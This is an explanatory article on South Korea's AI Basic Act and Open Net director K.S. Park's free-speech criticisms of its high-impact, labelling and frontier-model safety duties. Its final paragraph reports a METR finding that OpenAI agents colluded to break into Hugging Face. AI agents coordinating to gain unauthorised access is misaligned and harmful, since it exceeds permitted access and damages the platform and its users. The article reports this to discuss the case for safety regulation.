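# Open Net Korea's critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act and the bills behind it

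## The AI bills, the final Act and what Open Net has said about them

South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the country's AI industry and imposes transparency and safety duties on businesses that supply AI. Its full English title is the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and some writers call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024 after merging 19 bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science ministry) administers it. Only the European Union had adopted a general law on AI earlier.

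Open Net, a Korean digital rights group that criticizes the law, judges such laws mainly by their effects on free speech, privacy and access to data. Almost all of its comments on record come from its director, K.S. Park, who made his detailed criticisms after the Assembly had voted. An account of Open Net's position on "the AI bills" therefore needs to identify who was speaking and which text they were discussing.

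### Open Net and its director

Open Net grew out of a court victory against South Korea's "real name" rule, which required people to verify their identity before posting on any website with more than 100,000 daily users. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012. According to Open Net's own history, the group began with talks the following month between a major corporate donor and two scholars at Korea University Law School, Kim Keechang and Park Kyung-sin. They founded it in January 2013 with other activists and donors.

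The same history explains why activists and companies formed an alliance. In Korea, the government is the main source of restrictions on the internet. Its rules on users shrink the companies' market, and companies censor their users in response to the rules they face themselves. Open Net therefore tends to see a burden on an internet business as a likely burden on speech, and Park later reasoned about AI businesses in much the same way.

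OONI's *Open Net Korea* lists free expression, surveillance, net neutrality, open data, intellectual property and the reform of "innovation-blocking" regulation among Open Net's fields of work. In an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2024), Open Net researcher Kyoungmi Oh named the end of the real-name rule and the defence of net neutrality as the organisation's proudest achievements. In 2022 Open Net gathered 286,000 signatures against a bill to make content providers pay network fees, and the bill failed.

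Park Kyung-sin, who writes in English as K.S. Park, is a law professor and the co-founder and director of Open Net. According to UCI Law's profile *Kyung Sin Park "KS"*, he served from 2011 to 2014 on the Korean Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content and asks providers to block or remove it. He now calls that system administrative censorship. This experience is relevant to his comments on the Science ministry's powers over AI.

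### From the first bills to the vote

South Korean lawmakers were the first in the Asia-Pacific region to introduce a comprehensive AI bill, in 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The 21st National Assembly, which sat from May 2020 to May 2024, received nine AI bills, according to Legal 500's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*. In early 2023, the Assembly's science committee and the Science ministry were working on a merged text. That February, BSA (2023), which lobbies for software companies, sent both of them comments on a bill by the lawmaker Yoon Doo-hyun, which it understood would be the basis of the merged text. Progress then stalled, and all nine bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

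Meanwhile, other regulators were planning their own AI rules. In June 2023, the head of the data protection authority proposed grading AI rules by risk and basing them on principles, according to *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a survey of the pending bills by the law firm Shin & Kim. In March 2024, the Korea Communications Commission announced plans for a separate law to protect users of AI services, according to Legal 500's *TMT*.

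This jostling fits Sangchul Park's explanation of the law's eventual shape in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park teaches law at Seoul National University and is not the K.S. Park of Open Net. In his account, the Science ministry put speed ahead of quality because it wanted to extend its authority to AI, and it chose a milder version of the EU's model partly to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. He criticizes that model, so his reading of the ministry's motives is not neutral.

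The 22nd Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, and its members began filing AI bills again. They had filed 11 by late October, and a month later the committee had 19 to merge. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the Act's passage, lists five bills from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly. Many of the bills defined AI in the same words, as the electronic realisation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and the understanding of language.

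At the science committee's public hearing on 24 September 2024, Choi Kyung-jin, a Gachon University professor who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, asked for special exceptions to speed up innovation. Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* also notes that experts stressed regulation, even though the bills before them leaned towards promotion.

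The committee unanimously approved a single merged bill on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon. Lee Hae-min, an opposition member, had proposed the term "high-impact AI" for uses that call for extra duties. Sangchul Park traces the term to a Canadian bill, which expired in January 2025. Two days after the committee's vote, Lee said in an Asia Business Daily interview, *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, that the drafters had wanted an advanced law that would apply globally.

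The bill met more disagreement in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which approved it on 17 December. Members differed over the law's scope and over copyright in training data, and some objected to a new clause that let the Science ministry investigate companies. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that the ministry said later legislation could deal with such matters. Businesses were fairly relaxed about the bill. In Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, one industry official saw little to dispute in a bill with "only basic content" but warned that the industry would react badly if follow-up policies turned into regulation.

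The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and less than two weeks after his impeachment. Choi points out in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that support was still overwhelming in both camps. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and left a year for preparation.

Lawmakers amended the AI Basic Act before it took effect. A package passed on 31 December 2025 renamed and enlarged the national AI committee, defined training data and gave AI research institutes a legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that supplies thresholds and other details. The Science ministry then issued five sets of guidelines.

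### What the Act contains

Much of the Act concerns promoting AI, judging by the article headings listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). It has six chapters. After the general provisions, Chapter II establishes a national committee under the president, a policy centre and a safety institute, and requires the ministry to renew a master plan every three years. Chapter III, the longest, supports the industry with measures on standards, training data, small firms, regional clusters and data centres. Chapter IV begins with ethics principles and support for certification, then sets out the duties that matter most to Open Net. These cover transparency, including the labelling of AI output (Article 31); safety measures for models whose training computation exceeds a set threshold (Article 32); high-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35); and the appointment of a domestic representative by large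 foreign companies (Article 36). Article 40, in Chapter V, lets the ministry investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. Chapter VI contains the penalties, with fines of up to 30 million won, roughly US$20,000.

Most of these duties fall on what the Act calls an AI business. In the English wording supplied by CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, the term covers a developer, which "develops and provides" AI, and a deployer, which offers products or services that use a developer's AI. A user receives such a product or service and does not carry the duties of an AI business. An affected person is someone whom an AI system's decision concerns but who does not use the system, such as a job applicant whose application an employer sorts with AI.

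The line between deployer and user decides who must comply. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), which explains the ministry's transparency guidelines, classifies OpenAI as a developer and Wrtn Technologies, which sells a writing service built on AI models, as a possible deployer. Someone who only uses AI output to make their own content, such as a video made with OpenAI's Sora, counts as a user. K.S. Park, writing before those guidelines, interpreted "deployer" much more broadly, and his argument against the labelling duty relies on that interpretation.

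### Open Net's statements on AI

No Open Net opinion, press release, seminar or joint statement on the AI bills of 2023 or 2024 has come to light, and its view of those bills cannot be inferred from that. The group did comment on AI and on neighbouring laws in those years and afterwards:

- **18 December 2023, press release.** Open Net (2023) opposed two bills to amend the Network Act, a law on online services. One, by Park Sung-jung, would have punished people who spread false information, or video edited against the subject's will, with up to seven years in prison. The other would have let the communications regulator act against "false and manipulated" information. Open Net objected that an agency which settles what is true before a court does so is in effect a censor. The sponsor of this second bill was Yoon Doo-hyun, whose AI bill BSA had expected to become the basis of the 2023 committee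 text. Open Net's statement does not touch that one.
- **March 2024, conference session.** At the third Summit for Democracy, Open Net led a discussion of privacy and surveillance in the government's plans for AI digital textbooks.
- **27 February 2025, talk by Kyoungmi Oh.** She spoke at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, about data protection, the subject of Open Net's *[RightsCon 2025] Data Privacy in the Era of AI* (2025).
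- **26 September 2025, talk by K.S. Park.** Speaking to an association of Korean lawyers, he blamed copyright and data protection law for a shortage of training data. The summary that Open Net (2025) posted contains no criticism of the AI Basic Act.
- **1 October 2025, constitutional complaint.** Open Net (2025) challenged Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, which bans realistic AI-made campaign material for 90 days before an election. The group issued the accompanying statement in its own name.
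- **3–4 October 2025, speech by K.S. Park.** At a free speech summit in Nashville he criticised the enacted AI Basic Act directly, and Open Net (2025) published the speech on its site.
- **27 October 2025, talk by K.S. Park.** He spoke to lawmakers, officials and experts from Taiwan, Japan and Korea about training data. In the version that Open Net (2025) posted, the Korean AI law gets one sentence.

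The Nashville speech is the closest to an Open Net position on the Act, since the group published it under a headline beginning "Open Net speaks". Park argued in the speech that AI automates thinking, which free speech law protects, and that the Korean and EU laws burden it merely because people do it with a particular kind of software. He said high-impact fields already have their own regulation, so adding more might make it harder to use AI to meet existing safety and fairness standards. He also warned that the government's role in vetting high-impact AI could lead to censorship.

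He accepted some public intervention. He wanted wider access to training data, better privacy protection for the people whose data is used, and the removal of bias, hate and falsehood from the data. In another talk three weeks later, he shifted his emphasis, saying that the EU and Korean laws "really only require risk assessment" and regulate only AI's applications, not AI itself. He also suggested a rule that would force developers to clean up their training data while barring the government from deciding what to remove. The two talks are barely compatible, if his complaint is that the law focuses on the wrong things. Together they make it hard to describe him simply as an opponent of AI regulation.

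### The status of Park's chapter

Park's fullest treatment of the Act is a chapter on South Korea in *"That Violates My Policies"*, an October 2025 report on AI law and free expression from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led the project, wrote the chapters on the EU and the United States, and asked outside experts to cover the other countries. Park is the sole author of the Korean chapter. His biography there mentions his post at Open Net, but he does not claim to write on its behalf, and he refers to it in the third person when he reports on its campaigns.

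Part of the chapter overlaps with what Open Net has published. The argument about automated thinking also appears in the Nashville speech, and the election complaint, where Open Net wrote that technology is "merely a tool or means of expression", rests on a similar premise. But several of Park's most specific objections appear only in the chapter. He treats the labelling duty as compelled speech, a legal requirement to say something, which needs justification under free speech law. He also objects to the safety duties on large models and the rule on domestic representatives, and he raises the problem of prior restraint, meaning official control of expression without a court's review, in connection with the ministry's power to issue orders. Open Net may well share these views of Park's, but it has not published them as its own.

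Park was also writing before the law took effect, and before the decree, the guidelines and the December 2025 amendment. Sangchul Park argues that the ministry used its rule-making power to shift the regime's protection from affected persons towards users without changing the statute. Predictions about whom the ministry will treat as an AI business may no longer hold after that shift, though objections to the wording of an article still can.

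In the chapter, Park notes that the Act combined 19 earlier bills, but he assesses none of them and does not discuss the 2023 text. His criticism of the Act also applies to the committee's merged bill of November 2024 wherever the two texts agree. Press coverage from before the final vote confirms that the merged bill already let the Science ministry demand materials from companies and investigate violations, so Park's worry about Article 40 applies to that bill too. It probably does not apply to the bills that were merged, because the clause was added to the merged text. The committee's bill also covered high-impact AI, as Lee Hae-min's interview shows, though it may have worded the definition differently. Park's objections to the remaining articles are safest read as objections to the Act that the Assembly passed.

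## The "permit first, regulate later" principle and the definition of high-impact AI

Under "permit first, regulate later," companies may release new AI products by default, and the state restricts them only after problems appear. The South Korean government adopted the idea before any lawmaker put it in a bill. Sangchul Park recounts that the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019 promised a road map for AI regulation on that basis.

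A bill of 7 December 2022 included the policy as a clause. According to Shin & Kim, it would have allowed AI research and the launch of AI services first and regulated them only if something went wrong. For AI in high-risk areas, it would also have required advance notice to users and measures to make the system trustworthy. The merged text that a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved on 14 February 2023 kept the principle.

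The clause was declaratory, meaning that it stated a principle without requiring anyone to do anything. Opponents still fought it, while the Science ministry tried to keep it. In March 2023, civic groups called a press conference against a bill they thought served only the industry. In August, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly delete the clause and introduce human rights impact assessments. Sangchul Park believes the dispute helped to stall the bill.

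Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, objected in an article for APC that the merged bill gave providers no duty to control the risks of AI, set no penalties and offered no remedy to people whom AI harmed. The first point is hard to reconcile with the notice and trust duties in the December 2022 bill. Either the merged bill had dropped those duties, or Oh was discounting them because nobody could enforce them. Jinbonet and three other groups discounted similar unenforceable clauses in the 2024 bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), their joint opinion on the eleven bills then pending.

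A better reason for the objection is that regulating later works only if somebody notices the harm and can trace its cause. Oh pointed out that Korean law did not require anyone to check AI training data for bias or keep records that could be used to trace a fault. The joint opinion adds that suspects may never learn that the police have profiled them with AI. But supporters of the principle feared that, with the United States and China ahead, a law built around regulation would make Korea lose its "AI sovereignty", a phrase Shin & Kim report.

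Accounts differ on when lawmakers removed the clause. The four groups wrote in October 2024 that the previous Assembly had deleted it after their protests, but that two new bills, by Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young, had restored it. Sangchul Park dates the removal to the Assembly elected in 2024. Both accounts may be right if the first deletion lapsed with the old bill and lawmakers had to drop the clause again when they merged the new ones.

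The AI Basic Act contains no "permit first, regulate later" clause, though some of the idea survives in practice. A company needs no licence to launch an AI product, and the Act bans no use of AI outright. For the first year, the ministry intends to investigate only grave cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. It calls its approach "minimum necessary regulation". But Articles 33 and 34 require companies to act before anything has gone wrong, which a strict version of the principle would not allow.

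There is no known Open Net statement on the principle. K.S. Park mentions it once, in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. He writes that the Act's overall approach "is deemed" to follow it and that the government has usually treated new technologies this way. He takes this description from an overview of AI policy in ten jurisdictions, and he neither endorses nor criticizes the approach.

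### Which AI counts as high-impact

The Act reserves its heavier duties for high-impact AI. Article 2 sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. It must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and someone must use it in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the fields as follows:

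- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- systems for providing health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
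- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary education
- other fields that the government adds by decree

Nine of the eleven bills in the joint opinion used the term "high-risk-area AI" instead of "high-impact AI". The four groups objected to it because operating in a dangerous field does not by itself make a system dangerous. The Act's definition partly meets that objection, since the field alone does not qualify a system. The groups also wanted a longer list, including emotion recognition, immigration control and court rulings, among other things, but they mostly did not get it. Compared with the bill by Jeong Jeom-sig, which the groups treated as typical, the Act mainly adds the assessment of pupils and digital medical devices.

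Lee Hae-min, who proposed the term "high-impact", told Asia Business Daily that the fields it covers are not very different from those under "high-risk". Lee called the difference philosophical and said a law about impact should protect the people AI affects as well as those who use it. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. But the Act's list of high-impact fields does not include entertainment or voice cloning, so the high-impact rules would probably not help that celebrity unless the government added a field.

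### From the advance check to the six duties

Under Article 33, an AI business that provides AI, or a product or service using it, must review in advance whether the AI is high-impact. If necessary, it may ask the science minister to confirm its conclusion. The minister must then decide, and can set up an expert committee for advice. These articles require nothing further of a business that concludes its product is not high-impact.

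A business whose product does qualify has six duties under Article 34:

1. Draw up and operate a risk management plan.
2. Draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible.
3. Draw up and operate a plan to protect users.
4. Put people in charge of managing and overseeing the AI.
5. Prepare and keep documents that show what it has done for safety and trustworthiness.
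6. Take any further measures that the national AI committee decides on.

Sanctions are weak. A business that skips the Article 33 review, or gets it wrong, faces no penalty. A breach of Article 34 leads to a fine only if the business disobeys a correction order, according to DLA Piper. Under Article 35, suppliers of high-impact AI should also try to assess its effect on fundamental rights. FPF read this assessment as voluntary but encouraged by the requirement that public bodies give priority to products that have been assessed.

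### The complaint that the definition is vague

An unclear definition makes the advance check harder, and businesses said early on that the definition was not clear enough. BSA asked for a sharper definition of high-risk AI in 2021. On 3 December 2024, the news site My Daily quoted an industry source who said that companies could not tell whether the law covered their services, and who wanted concrete criteria such as model type and size. Five days after the final vote, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association repeated the complaint in a paper summarized in Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The paper stressed the early stages of development, when a firm may not know what its technology will do. At an Assembly hearing in February 2025, the industry asked the government to define the targets of regulation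 clearly in the decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

The government responded by narrowing the category. The ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI, dated 22 January 2026, covers the separate fields in more than a hundred pages. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on how far a human stays involved, rather than on the model's type or size. According to Sangchul Park's summary, the guideline covers electricity and water supply only if they are fully automated, health services only if medical staff cannot actively intervene, and hiring only if no person takes part in the decision. Cars count from Level 4, when they can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The summary mentions no condition about human involvement for school tests, and certain loan reviews count if AI significantly affects them.

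The enforcement decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if their operators comply with their sector's laws. The ministry has acknowledged that few current uses besides Level 4 self-driving cars qualify as high-impact and has said the rules are aimed at future risks.

Many firms can now tell whether their product counts as high-impact AI, because a product that leaves the decision to a person usually does not. Other critics think the government loosened the rules too much. When the draft decree was open for comment in late 2025, civil society groups called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. The exclusion also has a weak legal footing, because the statute's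 wording is as broad as before and the guideline does not bind the courts.

### Park's argument from the automation of thinking

K.S. Park approaches the category differently in his chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. He asks what could justify special duties on AI at all, and builds his answer in steps.

Park argues that automation magnifies the risks an activity already carries, as it did with farming, then transport and computation. States license drivers but not walkers, for example, because a motor makes movement more dangerous to others. He describes AI as the automation of thinking and decision-making.

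Park argues that thinking does no harm by itself. He relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and says this is why free expression protects mental activity. If an AI system drives a car, the danger comes from the driving. He concludes that the constitution permits duties on automated decision-making only in proportion to the risk it poses in a particular use. He adds that nobody regulated the use of ordinary software for writing or drawing, although it too magnifies the harm that words and pictures can do, and he sees no reason to treat large language models differently.

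The argument mostly favours the Act when applied to high-impact AI. Park finds the effect on free speech "generally contained" because the definition is limited to uses that may seriously affect safety or rights. He compares it to a law that punishes only speech posing a clear and present danger. Society has to regulate nuclear energy whether or not AI helps run the plant, and most of the other listed fields already have strict rules. Another layer of regulation seems reasonable to him "for the very reason that the decision-making is executed by machines, not humans".

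That last reason fits poorly with the rest. If automated thinking adds no danger of its own, a machine's part in the decision should not justify an extra layer of regulation. Park could reply that automation magnifies the risk of the underlying activity, as his example of the car suggests. But he grants that software magnifies the harms of communication too, so magnification alone cannot explain why he would regulate the power plant but not the writer. The distinction has to rest on the special protection that free speech law gives to expression. His Nashville speech is a further complication, because there he used the existing rules in high-impact fields as an argument against adding more.

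Park's chapter is more critical of Article 33, because it applies to every AI business whatever its product does. He infers that the lawmakers considered the use of AI dangerous in itself, and he disagrees. He says that a writer who once consulted 20 books can now draw on a billion through a language model, and that the main change is that a novice or a ten-year-old can produce an article of similar quality. He also argues that the duty "effectively forces submission to the government of all AI businesses", since a firm that fails to disclose its use of AI risks penalties if the product turns out to be high-impact. He does not call this prior restraint, because nobody needs the government's approval, but he considers it unusual by international standards.

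This overstates what Article 33 requires. The business does the review itself, and asking the ministry is optional. The check is also not unique to Korea. Sangchul Park identifies Article 6(4) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers, as its counterpart. Any law that covers only one class of products requires suppliers to work out whether theirs belong to it, so they would still have to do this if Article 33 were repealed. Park's worry is more plausible as a prediction about how firms will behave. A firm that cannot interpret the definition may ask the ministry to be safe, which would make the optional step compulsory in practice. The industry's complaint about vagueness therefore supports his worry more than his own reading of the article does. The 2026 guideline weakens the prediction, at least for products that clearly fall outside the category.

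He can also make this argument without accepting "permit first, regulate later". Proportionality allows strict rules for a dangerous activity before any accident has happened.

### A hiring tool and a writing tool

Suppose a developer builds software to select job applicants, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to reject a candidate. On K.S. Park's argument, the relevant activity is hiring, where a bad decision can deprive someone of a livelihood, so duties in proportion to that risk are justified. His point about existing rules is weaker here than for nuclear power, because in 2023 lawmakers were still proposing amendments that would make employers tell applicants about the use of AI, according to Shin & Kim. By his own logic, such a gap strengthens the case for new duties.

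The Act, as the ministry applies it, does not fit that reasoning well. If a recruiter makes the final choice, the tool is probably not high-impact, even if the recruiter nearly always follows its ranking. The developer has to do the advance check even though it may not know how its customers behave. If the employer lets the software decide alone, the six duties fall on the developer and the start-up. K.S. Park's theory justifies this burden by the risk to the rejected candidate, but in Sangchul Park's analysis of the guidelines, the employer is then the "user" whom the protection plan must serve, and the candidate is only an affected person. One of the guidelines recommends taking affected persons into account, but the statute's third duty mentions only users.

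Article 34 does not normally apply to a tool that drafts and polishes articles, because writing is not a listed field. The vendor still has to carry out the Article 33 review, which should take little time. K.S. Park would object even to that, on the grounds that writing is expression and carries no special danger. The burden seems too small to support much of a constitutional objection, unless the vendor feels obliged to consult the ministry.

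On his broad reading of "deployer", the duty would also apply to a journalist at a commercial outlet who improves an article with ChatGPT. The ministry counts the journalist as a user with nothing to check, but a court could still prefer the broader reading. Sangchul Park himself thinks the statutory term is a better fit for companies that put AI to use than for developers and resellers.

Article 33 is difficult to apply to a writing tool that can do other things. A customer might use a writing chatbot to sort CVs or judge loan applications, and the vendor cannot foresee every such use. The guidelines do not settle whether general-purpose models can count as high-impact. The presidential AI committee has told the ministry to exclude them explicitly, as part of a wider revision that would also make the statute protect the affected person instead of the user.

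## Labelling and the other duties placed on AI businesses

A writing tool that falls outside the high-impact rules still has to comply with Article 31, which requires AI businesses to disclose their use of AI. Companies find the article hard to apply. By late September 2026, the Science ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them about this duty, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. K.S. Park doubts that the state may demand such disclosure at all.

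### The three transparency duties

Article 31 contains three separate duties, and the sanctions differ, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out.

| Duty | When it applies | What the AI business must do | First sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, Article 31(1) | A product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | Tell users beforehand, for example on screen or in the terms of use | Fine of up to 30 million won |
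| Marking of output, Article 31(2) | A business provides generative AI, or a product or service that uses it | Mark the output as made by generative AI | Correction order |
| Disclosure of realistic synthetic media, Article 31(3) | The output is sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from reality | Make the AI origin clear to users | Correction order |

Park's claim that failing to label carries no penalty holds only until a company disobeys a correction order. The ministry can then fine the company, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes, and the fine can be as large as the one for a missing notice. Fines for either are unlikely before 22 January 2027, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year except in grave cases. The enforcement decree also waives some or all of the notice and marking duties where the use of AI is obvious or purely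 internal to the business.

The ministry's guidelines make the marking duty fairly light for text. A document-drafting service must show a logo in its interface and give a notice before use, but it does not have to label each draft, according to Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026). If users can download or share the output, the output itself must carry the mark. In a text file, the mark can go in the header or the metadata (hidden information stored with the file). A service that relies on a hidden mark must also tell the user at least once that AI made the output.

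Deepfakes, the realistic media covered by Article 31(3), need a mark that people can perceive, and a video normally has to show it for as long as the AI-made footage runs. If the deepfake is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the business must still disclose the use of AI but may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The guidelines accept a notice shown apart from the main content, or even an invisible mark.

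The ministry describes watermarking as a minimum safety device against AI's side effects, Digital Today reports. Companies mostly accept that aim, according to Jeong Ju-yeon (2026) in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper published by the start-up network Startup Alliance. But they have practical questions about whether work that AI has only edited counts as AI output, whether a label will survive when people share the file, and which company in a supply chain is responsible.

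### Compelled speech and the journalist's article

Park's objection, in his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, starts with Article 2, which defines AI products and services as those that AI helped to develop, manufacture, produce or distribute. Anyone who uses AI to provide such a product in the course of business is an AI business. So if a journalist at a commercial news outlet embellishes an article with ChatGPT, the article is an AI product and the Act applies to it.

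He makes the same point about Copilot, the generative AI in Microsoft's office software. Any journalist, academic or novelist who writes with it would have to label the result or notify their readers. Someone who casually uploads AI-made videos to YouTube would be exempt because they are not conducting business.

Park calls this compelled speech, since the writer has to reveal something they may prefer to keep private. He adds that freedom of expression includes the right to speak anonymously, and even in code that others cannot read, citing a 2015 report on encryption and anonymity by David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression. Given that right, he does not see what would justify the duty.

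Under the ministry's guidelines, the result is the opposite, because the journalist counts as a user. Shin & Kim illustrate this with software that makes film actors look younger. Article 31 applies to the company that develops the software and to a company that sells it to studios as a service, but not to the studio that uses it in a film or the streaming platform that shows the film. By the same reasoning, Microsoft has to tell the journalist that Copilot is generative AI, but the journalist does not have to give readers any such notice.

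That makes Park's example much weaker in practice, though his reading of the statute was reasonable when he published it. The same month, CCIA complained that the Act and the draft decree used the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently. A court could still adopt Park's reading, and only an amendment would give writers certainty. In its Korean note, Shin & Kim considers content makers likely to count as users but advises judging each case separately.

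Some publishers are AI businesses even under the ministry's interpretation. A game studio whose characters converse through AI has to identify them as AI, and an entertainment company has to do the same for a virtual singer who chats with fans. A newspaper that offered its readers a chatbot would presumably have to label it too. Park's category fits these companies well, because they communicate with the public through AI and the law requires them to add a statement of their own.

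Anonymity is a weak argument that the labelling requirement is unjustified, because a label discloses the use of AI but not the author's name. A better argument would be that readers may discount good work once they know AI helped with it, so a writer can have an honest reason not to disclose it. Park does not develop this point. He also does not cite a Korean ruling on compelled speech, so it is hard to tell how the Constitutional Court would approach the question.

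American lawyers take a related argument seriously. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) argues that state laws forcing AI firms to disclose information may conflict with the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. The paper covers what developers must reveal about their models and training data, however. A label on a video raises a narrower issue, and US doctrine would not settle a Korean case.

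Park's proportionality test is more helpful here than the idea of compelled speech. A realistic fake video can deceive people about what somebody did, and a visible mark reduces that risk with little burden. The test therefore favours Article 31(3). Article 31(2) is harder to defend because it covers all generative output, including a harmless product description. Allowing a hidden mark keeps the burden small, but Park can still ask what danger the mark is meant to prevent.

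Labels also do little about some of the worst uses of AI. In January 2026 xAI's model Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act would have required a watermark on such pictures without protecting the people in them. Viewers can see from a watermark that a picture is fake, which helps somewhat against deception but hardly reduces the humiliation of the person shown. South Korea deals with sexual deepfakes mainly through criminal law.

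### The bills on watermarks

Several lawmakers want to change the labelling rules, and some of their bills would make Park's objection more serious. They start from a gap in the Act. An AI business has to attach a mark, but nobody faces a penalty for removing it later, and instructions for doing so circulate on YouTube and social media. Digital Today describes two bills introduced in 2026 to close that gap:

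- **Kim Dae-sik, People Power Party.** His amendment to the AI Basic Act would require a code, text or symbol in the output itself that users can clearly identify. Damaging, forging or altering the mark would become an offence, with penalties that include a fine of up to 20 million won.
- **Cho In-cheol, Democratic Party.** His amendment to the Network Act would ban people from damaging, forging or altering a watermark when they distribute AI-made content. Large platforms would have to support watermarks and take technical measures to protect them. Fines would go up to 10 million won.

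Kim's bill would seem to end the option of marking a text only in its metadata. It might also apply to the journalist whom the guidelines exempt. If Copilot put a visible mark on a draft, the journalist could be committing a crime by deleting the mark before publication. The journalist would then be under pressure to disclose the use of AI, which is close to the situation Park described in 2025.

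Another bill to amend the Network Act could go further by imposing a labelling duty on people who post content. That is how Shin & Kim's Korean note describes it, but the firm's English version mentions only publishers of advertisements. If the Korean note is right, the duty would apply directly to individual speakers, including the casual YouTube user whom Park assumed to be safe.

Other lawmakers are moving in the opposite direction. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that Kim Woo-young and 16 colleagues introduced a bill on 8 July to exempt content in which AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. If extended to text, the exemption would cover an article that a journalist had used AI only to polish. Later that month, Ahn Cheol-soo proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that companies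 selling services to the public add visible ones. This would clarify who is responsible for labelling, as the industry has asked, but it would not address Park's question about why labelling should be required.

Changes to the Act now look more likely than a separate AI labelling law. On 6 November 2026, the presidential AI committee decided that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

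### Safety duties above the compute threshold

Article 32 is aimed at the largest AI models. The decree sets the compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps performed during training. The AI must also use the most advanced technology and be likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. If an AI meets all three conditions, the business must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

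Park objects that the duty applies without evidence of danger. He says the state may restrict speech only when it is likely to cause external harm, as the American "clear and present danger" test requires. In his view, the government "has not produced any reason to believe AI presents a clear danger", which makes the duty hard to reconcile with due process. He acknowledges that the article carries no direct penalty, but expects that companies that ignore it could face civil claims.

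The decree's extra conditions partly address his objection, since the amount of computation is no longer the only criterion. The test he borrows also fits Article 32 poorly, because courts use it to decide when the state may punish or suppress speech, whereas Article 32 makes a company study its product and report on it. A government can reasonably ask for such a study before it knows how dangerous the product is, because the study is one way to find out.

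Later events have also weakened his factual claim. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in, which happened after Park's chapter came out in October 2025, gives governments a concrete reason to ask developers of advanced AI about safety, though it does not show that 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the right threshold. Ahn Se-jun reports that Korean lawmakers proposed going beyond Article 32 in the summer of 2026, with one bill on setting the permissions of AI agents in advance and another that would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security.

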